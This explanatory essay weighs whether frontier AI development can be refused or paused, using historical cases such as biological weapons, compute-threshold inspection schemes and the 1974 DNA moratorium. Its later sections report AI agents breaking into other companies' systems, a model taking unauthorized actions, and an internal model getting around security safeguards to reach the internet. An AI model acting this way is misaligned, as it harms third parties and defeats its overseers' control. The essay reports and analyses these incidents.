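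In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Western experts suspected a laboratory leak, according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001). Nobody could send inspectors to find out. The full scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989 and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, followed in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted to President George H. W. Bush that a weapons accident had caused the outbreak. By then the Soviet Union, and briefly Russia, had been breaking the treaty for most of two decades.

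The United States could not prove its own compliance either. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, American disinformation may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped its own programme. Inspections might not have changed Soviet policy, but without them Soviet officials who wanted a programme could always argue that the Americans were cheating too.

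The treaty still gave other governments a clear rule against biological weapons, and those that broke it had to hide the work and could not openly threaten anyone with the results. For about 20 years it was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, as a CISSM presentation (2019) notes. Most countries have kept to it, but most of them had little use for biological weapons, so the treaty worked best among countries with the least temptation to break it. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The disputed points included companies' trade secrets and the secrecy of defensive research. Outsiders still do not know what has happened inside three Russian military laboratories since 1992.

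### Frontier AI: large buildings, hidden work

Frontier AI partly meets this condition. Training is easier to detect than anything that happens afterwards, because a training site with 100,000 GPUs needs a very large building, heavy power lines and a cooling system, all of which satellites can photograph. But a data centre used to train a model looks much the same from outside as one used to run models for users.

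Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that inspectors won't be able to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings. Armed forces and companies will also use AI in so many ways that such access could expose many other secrets. This is a strong argument against a treaty on military AI software, but a weaker one against a treaty on training, because training currently requires thousands of specialised chips in a few places.

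Coe and Vaynman point out that enriching uranium takes large plants and a lot of time, while turning it into a bomb is a smaller job that a state could do at many military bases. Nuclear inspectors therefore concentrate on enrichment. The closest equivalent in AI is a large training run.

Daley places frontier AI between missile silos and biotechnology. The chips are fairly easy to count, but the same site may serve a chatbot, a research team and an intelligence agency. To find out whether a site trained a forbidden model, an inspector may ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can expand its computing power, which sites matter to its armed forces and how a company trains its best models.

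### How a compute threshold would work

A compute threshold is a legal limit on the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The most detailed scheme comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would work roughly like this:

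1. Governments set two thresholds. Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, and anyone who plans to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and has to accept monitoring.
2. Governments register AI chips. They follow new ones from the factory and look for existing ones through compulsory reporting, sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers.
3. Owners move their chips into monitored data centres. They may keep small groups elsewhere, up to the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.
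4. Inspectors check whether the chips in those data centres are training new models or running existing ones. At first they have continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do much of this work.
5. If the records do not match the number of chips or the power used, inspectors can demand a closer look.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense given how fast the chips run. If an H100 completes about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A site with 100,000 H100s would pass the upper threshold in under three hours, so monthly visits would be far too infrequent.

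The records of large sites would also have to be very accurate. In 30 days, 10,000 such chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A 4% error in that total would be as large as the upper threshold. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

Daley examines a weaker agreement in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs but could still carry them out. This would give each side some warning of what the other was building and would be easier to accept, but a country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

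### What a threshold would miss

Monitoring would not cover small groups of chips, which is acceptable only while nobody can train a dangerous model on them. Governments could lower the size at which monitoring starts, but they would then have to inspect many more universities and small companies, each with its own secrets to protect.

More efficient training methods would gradually make any fixed limit too generous. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the upper limit. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the slowest estimate Barnett cites, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research itself. Research is much harder to monitor than a data centre, and Scher and colleagues would rely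 partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

A limit on training would also miss the gains from giving existing models more computing power for each problem. Daley therefore regards training compute as a useful near-term warning sign, and expects the parties would need to change what they monitor as the technology develops.

Copied models are the hardest problem. Barnett argues that once other countries know a dangerous model exists, the owner may be unable to convince them that it deleted every copy, even if it did. Inspectors would then have to monitor everyone with enough chips to run the model. A threshold therefore works much better before anyone has trained such a model.

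### What is ready today

Some of what is needed to detect a breach already exists. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and few companies make the chips. Some laws also set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and a 2025 California law set a threshold of 10²⁶. But these laws add duties for developers without forbidding the training. They also depend mainly on developers' own reports, which a rival government would hardly accept as proof.

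Human inspectors could start soon if governments let them in. The devices that would replace many of their visits are much less certain. Much like the missile sensor used in 1987, they would have to confirm that a chip had not done forbidden training without revealing what the chip had done. Daley reports that researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six narrow tasks, but whether these methods would work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

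Better technology may not make agreement easier. AI can help a monitor find suspicious activity, but it can also help the monitor extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including records stored years earlier. Daley worries about a vicious circle. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's politicians then demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spying.

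Joint tests might slow this process by showing both sides what a method can detect and what it reveals. An international group of scientists ran such tests of methods for detecting nuclear explosions, and developed much of the monitoring system before governments agreed on the treaty. That work took two decades, which is far too long for a technology that changes every few months.

A much cruder check is available now. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips have no power. This would reveal very little about how anyone trains a model, but it would only cover chips the inspectors knew about, and people would lose the AI services those chips provide.

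## How the conditions combine, and how far the historical evidence can be trusted

Judging every case by the same rules can show which conditions most often accompany a lasting refusal. The rules below apply to the situation at the time of each decision. A high score always favours refusal, so a very valuable technology scores low on "modest benefit".

| Condition | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
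| Few capable actors | Five or fewer | Six to 30, or more if all need a scarce input | More than 30, with no such input |
| Modest benefit | Under $1 billion a year for the actor with most to gain, or a weapon of doubtful use | $1–10 billion a year, a useful but replaceable weapon, or something many families badly want | Over $10 billion a year, or a decisive weapon |
| Visible harm | The public saw serious harm and knew the cause | Harm was limited, in dispute or confined to tests | No proven harm, or harm too diffuse to trace |
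| Substitute | Does most of the job | Does part of the job or still needs work | None |
| Taboo | Most people in the field find the act shameful | Opinion is divided | Few people find it shameful |
| Detection | Outsiders would probably notice in time to respond | Outsiders would need inspectors, informers or luck | A builder could hide the work for years |

The next table applies these rules to 14 historical cases and to frontier AI as of December 2026. A high score counts for two points and a medium score for one.

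| Case | Few actors | Modest benefit | Visible harm | Substitute | Taboo | Detection | Points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Germany | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | High | 10 | Held |
| Poison gas since 1925 | Low | Medium | High | High | High | High | 9 | Mostly held |
| GM crops in Europe | Medium | High | Low | High | Medium | High | 8 | Held |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High | 8 | Held until the first vaccines |
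| CFCs | Medium | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium | 7 | Held |
| Biological weapons | Low | High | Medium | High | High | Low | 7 | Mostly held |
| Human cloning | Low | High | Medium | High | High | Low | 7 | Held |
| Heritable gene editing | Low | High | Medium | High | High | Low | 7 | Mostly held |
| Nuclear weapons | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | 6 | Mostly held |
| Solar geoengineering | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | 6 | Held so far |
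| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 7 | Failed |
| Leaded petrol, 1925–26 | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | High | 7 | Failed |
| IVF | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low | 3 | Failed |
| Encryption export controls | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | 1 | Failed |
| **Frontier AI** | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | 4 | No refusal yet |

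The ten refusals that held average 7.5 points, and the four that failed average 4.5. Frontier AI has 4, fewer than any refusal that held. But the total is a crude measure because it weights all six conditions equally. Refusals of the hydrogen bomb and leaded petrol failed with 7 points each, while refusals of nuclear weapons and geoengineering held with 6.

Some of the scores are also debatable. Poison gas would score high on modest benefit if Devereaux is right that strong armies have little use for it. Nuclear weapons score medium on taboo because the taboo covers using them but not owning them.

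### Refusals that held with a condition missing

Five of the six conditions score low in at least one refusal that held, so none of those five seems to be necessary. European governments kept out GM crops without proof that they had harmed anyone. The world phased out CFCs even though people didn't see owning a refrigerator as shameful. The refusal to clone children has held even though many laboratories could probably try it. Most countries have gone without nuclear weapons despite their enormous military value. Germany closed its reactors although the operators expected almost €3 billion a year in extra profit from keeping them open.

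Countries also make arms control agreements that include no way to check compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% provided for no oversight. A breach of such an agreement might still be noticed, since some weapons, such as battleships, are hard to hide.

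When breaches are hard to detect, it is hard to know whether a refusal has held. Someone who made this table in 1985 might have recorded almost no breaches of the ban on biological weapons, because the full scale of the Soviet programme was still secret. Likewise, the cloning row would look the same if a cloned child had been born in secret.

The exception is the availability of a substitute. All ten refusals that held had at least a partial one, and the two cases without one both failed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, cite a similar finding by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof that countries resist banning a weapon that is their only means of achieving some goal.

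Ten cases are too few to establish whether a lasting refusal requires a substitute. If a fifth of all lasting refusals had no substitute, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Frontier AI scores medium on this condition because existing models and narrow systems could do part of what people expect from stronger ones.

### Failures with several conditions in place

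The hydrogen bomb and leaded petrol both score high on two conditions: few actors and easy detection. Only two countries could build the bomb, and American advisers expected a test to reveal any breach. A single manufacturer sold the petrol additive openly. These conditions make a refusal easier to keep, but they don't give anyone a reason to refuse.

Scharre and Lamberth make a similar distinction for arms control. An agreement has to be desirable, which depends on a weapon's military value and how horrible people think it is. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on desirability. An agreement also has to be feasible, which depends on the number of countries involved, the clarity of the rule, and whether countries can follow the rule and check on each other.

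The table fits this fairly well. Modest benefit, visible harm, a substitute and a taboo all give people reasons to refuse. Nine of the ten refusals that held score high on at least one of these four conditions, and none of the failed refusals do. The tenth is geoengineering, which no government has seriously tried to deploy. Frontier AI doesn't score high on any of them, so in this respect it looks more like the failed refusals.

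A high score on one condition is still not enough, as two failures outside the table show. Before the Second World War, governments agreed to limits on submarine warfare and on the bombing of undefended cities. People knew how horrible both could be, but the limits collapsed during the war. Scharre and Lamberth think the limits failed partly because they allowed some uses and forbade others. For example, a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship became an easy target.

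Complete bans have generally done better than partial ones because everyone can tell what they forbid, but even complete bans sometimes contain exceptions that are easy to miss. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions seems to ban them all, but its definition leaves out some weapons that scatter smaller explosives. Australia made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges.

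### How the conditions affect each other

Another problem with adding up points is that the conditions affect one another. The CFC treaty encouraged companies to develop substitutes, which made the next round of cuts cheaper. The taboo on poison gas discouraged armies from preparing to use it, which made the gas less useful. A case that scores high on four conditions may therefore have only two separate advantages, one of which produced the other two high scores.

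Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. The United States and the Soviet Union followed very complicated rules on missiles. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to there being only two parties. The rules also applied in peacetime, when neither side was under pressure to win a battle.

In AI, losing one condition could seriously weaken others. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, many of which make others worse. If countries refuse inspections, for instance, nobody can track the chips properly. Untracked chips make every improvement in training methods more dangerous, because more people can use it in secret. According to Barnett, eight of the 15 could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model, and five are almost impossible to reverse, including progress in training methods and the release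 of a dangerous model.

Detection can also get harder while everyone obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that starts cheating later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. If a secret project would take 12 months at the start of a pause and the available computing power doubles each year, the same project would take six weeks after three years. If observers have a 10% chance per month of noticing the project, their chance of catching it before it finishes falls from 72% to about 15%. A pause that lets chip production continue may therefore need stricter monitoring every year.

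### Frontier AI under two disputed assumptions

AI's scores depend on questions that experts have not settled, such as how cheap it will become to train a dangerous model and whether stronger models would endanger their builders as much as anyone else. The table shows how the answers would change the scores.

| Condition | Now | If training becomes very cheap | If leaders believe stronger models endanger their makers |
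|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Modest benefit | Low | Low | High |
| Visible harm | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Substitute | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Taboo | Low | Low | Low |
| Detection | Medium | Low | Medium |
| **Points** | **4** | **2** | **6** |

Controlling chips would lose most of its value if training needed little computing power. In the extreme case Barnett describes, a single consumer GPU would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on computing power would be close to useless. Jeffrey Heninger is more hopeful in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. During a long pause, money and talented people would move to other industries, and Heninger expects progress in training methods to slow dramatically. That happened to some extent with nuclear power, where even recent reactors mostly use designs from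 before 1970. The argument is weaker if the pause is short, because companies would have strong reason to keep their researchers, or if AI models can do much of the research.

The danger to the makers matters because it would change what each country gains by going ahead alone. If American and Chinese leaders both believed that a much stronger model would probably escape its makers' control, neither would want to build one, even if the other did. AI would then have as many points as nuclear weapons. But the leaders would have to believe in the danger, and so far both governments treat a lead in AI as an advantage.

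If both assumptions were true, AI would again have 4 points, but with a different profile. Like biological weapons, many could make it in secret and few would have a good reason to want it, though the Soviet Union made biological weapons anyway. Four of the ten refusals that held had known breaches, and most of the breaches did limited damage. If Korzekwa is right that a single AI system might endanger everyone, even that record would not be good enough.

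### Missing records and missing failures

Any such table can include only recorded cases. A weapon that an army used leaves much more evidence than one that a committee rejected, which may leave only a memo. Writing for Verfassungsblog, Maas mentions Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The plan never went beyond the design stage, and few people have heard of it.

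This can make refusal look rarer than it is. Suppose people thought of 200 dangerous technologies, built half of them and refused the rest. If historians know about 90 of those built but only 30 of those refused, they will conclude that people refused a quarter of these technologies, when the true share is half.

Maas has tried to correct for this with the longlist of about 160 candidates, but the ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to AI are subjective. Some candidates will probably turn out not to be refusals.

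Collecting more successful refusals would still not show what makes refusals succeed, because they need to be compared with failures. The AI Impacts project looks specifically for temptations that people resisted. Suppose 8 of 10 such cases involved a strong taboo, but so did 32 of 40 failed attempts. Refusals would then have lasted 20% of the time with a taboo (8 of 40) and 20% of the time without one (2 of 10), so the taboo would have made no difference. The scoring table above has only four failures, so it can do little to rule out this possibility.

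Scharre and Lamberth include failures in their list, which runs from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to cluster munitions. Of its 44 entries, 29 were at least partly successful, 12 failed or later collapsed, and three have unknown outcomes. The success rate among those with known outcomes is surprisingly high, at 71%. But the list covers only weapons that somebody tried to control, and countries usually compete without trying to control the weapons involved. Several of the successes also required countries to give up little, such as the bans on putting weapons on the moon and nuclear weapons on the seabed.

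The entries are not independent either. The ban on land mines probably made the ban on cluster munitions easier, and old prohibitions on poison helped the ban on modern chemical weapons. Success can also be temporary. The list includes the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals as successes, but Tefera and colleagues note that the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

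Hatz describes a related problem with relying heavily on nuclear weapons as a historical case. Their history happened only once, so nobody can see what would have followed if, say, the Soviet Union had accepted the Baruch Plan. The evidence also covers a limited period. Heninger says that most of the known long pauses have lasted about 50 years, which helps in judging whether a pause could last a century but is very little help in judging whether one could last a thousand years.

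### Hindsight

Maas thinks people underestimate restraint partly because they assume that a government would have raced to develop a technology if it had seen any chance of success. A refusal can also create evidence for this assumption, because engineers stop improving a technology that nobody will buy, and decades later it looks inferior.

People who hope to find restraint can make the opposite mistake. Maas writes that electric cars matched petrol cars' share of the American market in the 1900s, but declined because drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. If so, electric cars declined for cultural reasons even though the technology worked.

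A simpler explanation is that the batteries were poor. The energy a battery can store for its weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, and early electric cars had far less. Ideas about masculinity probably mattered less than this. Still, the two explanations overlap. Electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made short trips and did not need cranking by hand, and higher sales might have paid for better batteries. Either way, this was a lost competition and not a refusal, because nobody decided to give up electric cars over a danger.

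Airships, which AI Impacts includes among its possible cases, are harder to classify. The Hindenburg burned in front of cameras in 1937, but aeroplanes were also getting faster and cheaper. People will emphasise either the visible harm or the competition from aeroplanes, depending on whether they already believe that people sometimes refuse useful technologies.

Knowing the outcome can influence the scoring in the same way. A scorer may call a technology's benefit modest because people gave it up. One remedy would be to have several historians score each case using only documents from before the decision, without discussing the result. Until somebody does that, a difference of one or two points means little.

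### What protest added

Protest can turn a visible harm or a moral objection into pressure on a government, though it is not one of the six conditions. Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in protests against AI, tried to estimate how much protest had contributed, defining it broadly to include open letters and other public campaigns. Each estimate is the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them, in percentage points.

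| Outcome | What protest added |
|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 points |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| European halt to new GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear exit | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
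| Kazakhstan giving up Soviet nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter CFC treaty, 1990 | 1–10 |

If Germany had a 40% chance of leaving nuclear power without protests, for example, these figures would give it a 50–70% chance with them.

The ranges are best read as informed guesses. Harrison spent only a few hours reading about most of the cases, though the one on GM crops rests on a longer study. The work has at least one factual error, dating the Saami Council's letter against SCoPEx to 2022 instead of 2021. Harrison first treated each outcome as certain once people had protested, which exaggerates the effect, but changed the definition after a reader objected. Nearly all the cases are successes, so the estimates provide little evidence of how often protest fails.

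The effects of protest are also hard to separate from those of the events that prompted it. Fukushima brought huge crowds onto German streets, but it also frightened politicians directly. Even so, the low estimates for treaties seem plausible. A university can cancel a balloon flight after one angry letter, but a treaty needs several governments to agree, and each has other reasons for what it does.

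### Which technologies AI resembles

How hopeful the historical record looks depends on which technologies count as similar to AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, compares it to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, which have many uses and lead to further inventions. In the 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman argues that for these technologies "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire went without a printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out most of the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave in. Suleyman regards nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they are so hard to build.

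One of Harrison's two replies is that something inevitable in the long run can still be delayed. If the delay lasts for decades, people may have time to make the technology safer. Heninger's work on nuclear power supports this. No American nuclear plant whose construction began after 1978 was finished until 2023. Few people in 1978 would have predicted that, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

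Harrison also argues that the forces driving a technology matter more than how many uses it has. Individual inventors and small workshops developed the printing press and the telephone, and no government could have watched them all. A few very large companies build frontier AI, amid rivalry between the United States and China. In Harrison's view, this makes nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels and GM crops better comparisons for it than the printing press or the telephone. People restrained several of these even though companies or governments badly wanted them.

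Some of Harrison's evidence is now out of date. In 2023 OpenAI was worth around $30 billion, and Harrison could reasonably say that biotechnology companies had spent more on lobbying than AI companies. By late 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was well above that valuation. Critics of Harrison's comparison also doubt that governments ever considered CFCs or GM crops as important to national power as they consider AI. The rivalry that Harrison mentions may leave fewer companies to regulate, but it makes governments less willing to regulate them.

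Suleyman's comparison may fit the use of AI, which has already spread to offices, schools and armies and would be extremely hard to reverse, while Harrison's may fit the training of frontier models, which still takes enormous sites and scarce chips. Scharre and Lamberth similarly think that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably impossible because the technology has so many uses, but that countries could agree to forbid particular military uses.

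Maas agrees that history offers more examples of restraint than most people expect, but doubts that AI will be one of them because it lacks most of the features that made past projects easier to stop. The United States could cancel its nuclear-powered aircraft without upsetting any customers, whereas AI developers have paying customers for each generation of models, so stopping is never easy.

A single Soviet committee could end OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, but no committee has that power over frontier AI. A government could take control of its own AI companies, but it might then be even less willing to stop development, since it would have funded the work and would expect a military advantage from it.

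Public dislike of AI is the one feature on Maas's list that has clearly grown stronger since the essay appeared in 2022. That could make restrictions popular, but politicians would find it easier to limit the next models than to take away the current ones.

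## Pauses that AI developers impose on themselves

A pause of a few weeks is much easier to keep than a lasting refusal. A company that stops for two months loses two months of progress, however valuable the technology may eventually become. Its customers can keep using existing products, the pause doesn't depend on anyone finding the work shameful, and a rival who cheats gains only a short lead. But the companies still need a reason to stop now, something useful to do with the time, and a way to decide when to start again. They also have to expect that they will keep their place in the market.

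### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists met these requirements in 1974. A year earlier, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had shown how to put foreign DNA into a bacterium, which copied the DNA each time it divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some scientists worried that a modified strain could escape and spread a cancer-causing gene or resistance to antibiotics, and nobody knew how likely that was.

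In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, and Berg had already shelved an experiment of the second kind. The pause lasted about seven months, and no one is known to have broken it.

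In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions. On the last evening, lawyers explained that anyone who fell ill could sue the scientists and their universities, which seems to have helped the others agree. The group recommended that most work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would stay off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later.

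Scientists complied with the pause even though there was no taboo against the experiments and no proven harm from them. They did so partly because the pause was narrow and left them plenty of other work. The people asking for it led the field and were giving up experiments of their own, and a few public agencies controlled most of the money. Scientists also had little reason to cheat in secret, because they work to publish and could not publish a forbidden experiment without admitting to it.

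Little money was at stake yet. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. Compliance slipped once laboratories were racing to copy the insulin gene. In early 1977, within two years of the Asilomar conference, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, committed a small breach by using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with certified DNA.

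An AI company, by contrast, pays for its own research and can benefit from a model without telling anyone, by using it internally to write code or design the next one.

### The letter of March 2023

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had founded a new AI company that March. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, no major laboratory paused, and development did not slow meaningfully during the six months.

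Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. A company could therefore comply with part of the letter without changing its plans, which makes it hard to tell what any voluntary pause achieves.

Most of the signers had no large training run to give up, unlike the biologists of 1974, and there was no agreed plan for how to use the time. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. In Amodei's view, studying their alignment (whether they reliably do what their developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but the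 extra time could also have gone into security, law and methods of inspection.

### The petition of July 2026

By 2026, some of the people developing AI were themselves asking for a slower pace. In February, Anthropic replaced a pledge that could have stopped a release with goals that it publishes and grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But on 4 June, the company became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, Axios reported. The two decisions are consistent if a pause achieves much only when other developers join it.

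The petition "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

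The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures a day later. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early tally that shows large differences between the companies.

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

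The employee numbers are rough figures from LinkedIn. The signers were a small minority, but they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the petition as companies.

Mowshowitz thinks the statement's caution was a strength, because people could sign it without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it soft-pedalling. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

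### What the companies stopped

The break-ins led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause part of their AI training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks. Anthropic paused only the higher-risk kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models, for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. By 1 September most of the training had resumed, but some risky environments remained on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring.

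Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had some pretraining researchers work on safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old job. The biologists' pause ended in a similar way, with work resuming only once it met a standard, but in this case Anthropic set the standard and decided whether it had met it.

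OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, but introduced the model in September. That month it also delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

Amodei's essay of 12 September asked for more than repairs. It gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the break-ins suggested that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

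1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but the companies had not agreed on a common limit. In early September, before Amodei's essay, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) had called for a pacing framework that the laboratories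 would negotiate with each other and outsiders could verify.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's parameters from theft and improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if needed. Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve later models.

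The table separates the main promises and requests from what the companies had done by early December.

| Date | Promise or request | Action |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | No major laboratory paused |
| July 2026 | Government help in building tools for a slowdown | Two companies endorsed the request |
| July–September 2026 | Safer training after the break-ins | Two companies paused some training for weeks, then resumed most of it |
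| September 2026 | Outside evaluators and a slower common pace | Evaluators began work at Anthropic; no common limit |
| November 2026 | At least six weeks' delay and a 14-day wait | The delay had begun; the wait applies to future models |

An outsider can't easily tell whether the six-week pause changed anything. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake. Evaluators embedded in the company could find out by comparing its plans from before the decision with its use of chips afterwards.

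### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group's model simulates how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the main assumption is that Anthropic postpones one pretraining run while the rest of its research continues. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

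1. Without the delay, the new model would be ready six weeks earlier and would start helping with research.
2. With the delay, researchers use the best existing model during those weeks. It is somewhat less helpful, but they still make progress.
3. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned since November, so the result should be better than a model started in November.
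4. The lasting loss is therefore only the extra research that the new model would have done in those six weeks.

A simple formula shows how small that loss can be:

*D* = *L* × (1 − *v*₀/*v*₁)

*D* is the final postponement, *L* is the length of the delay, and *v*₀ and *v*₁ are the speeds of research with the old and the new model. If research with the old model runs at 94% of the speed it would have with the new one, a 42-day delay leads to a final postponement of 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days. The 94% is chosen here to match the forecast, and the group's own model is far more detailed, but the formula shows how the postponement depends on the speedup from the new model. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay would lead to a postponement of 21 days, and if all research stopped, the postponement would be 42 days.

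Lifland thinks the 2 to 3 days are a slight underestimate. Even if the true figure were a week, most of the six weeks would disappear.

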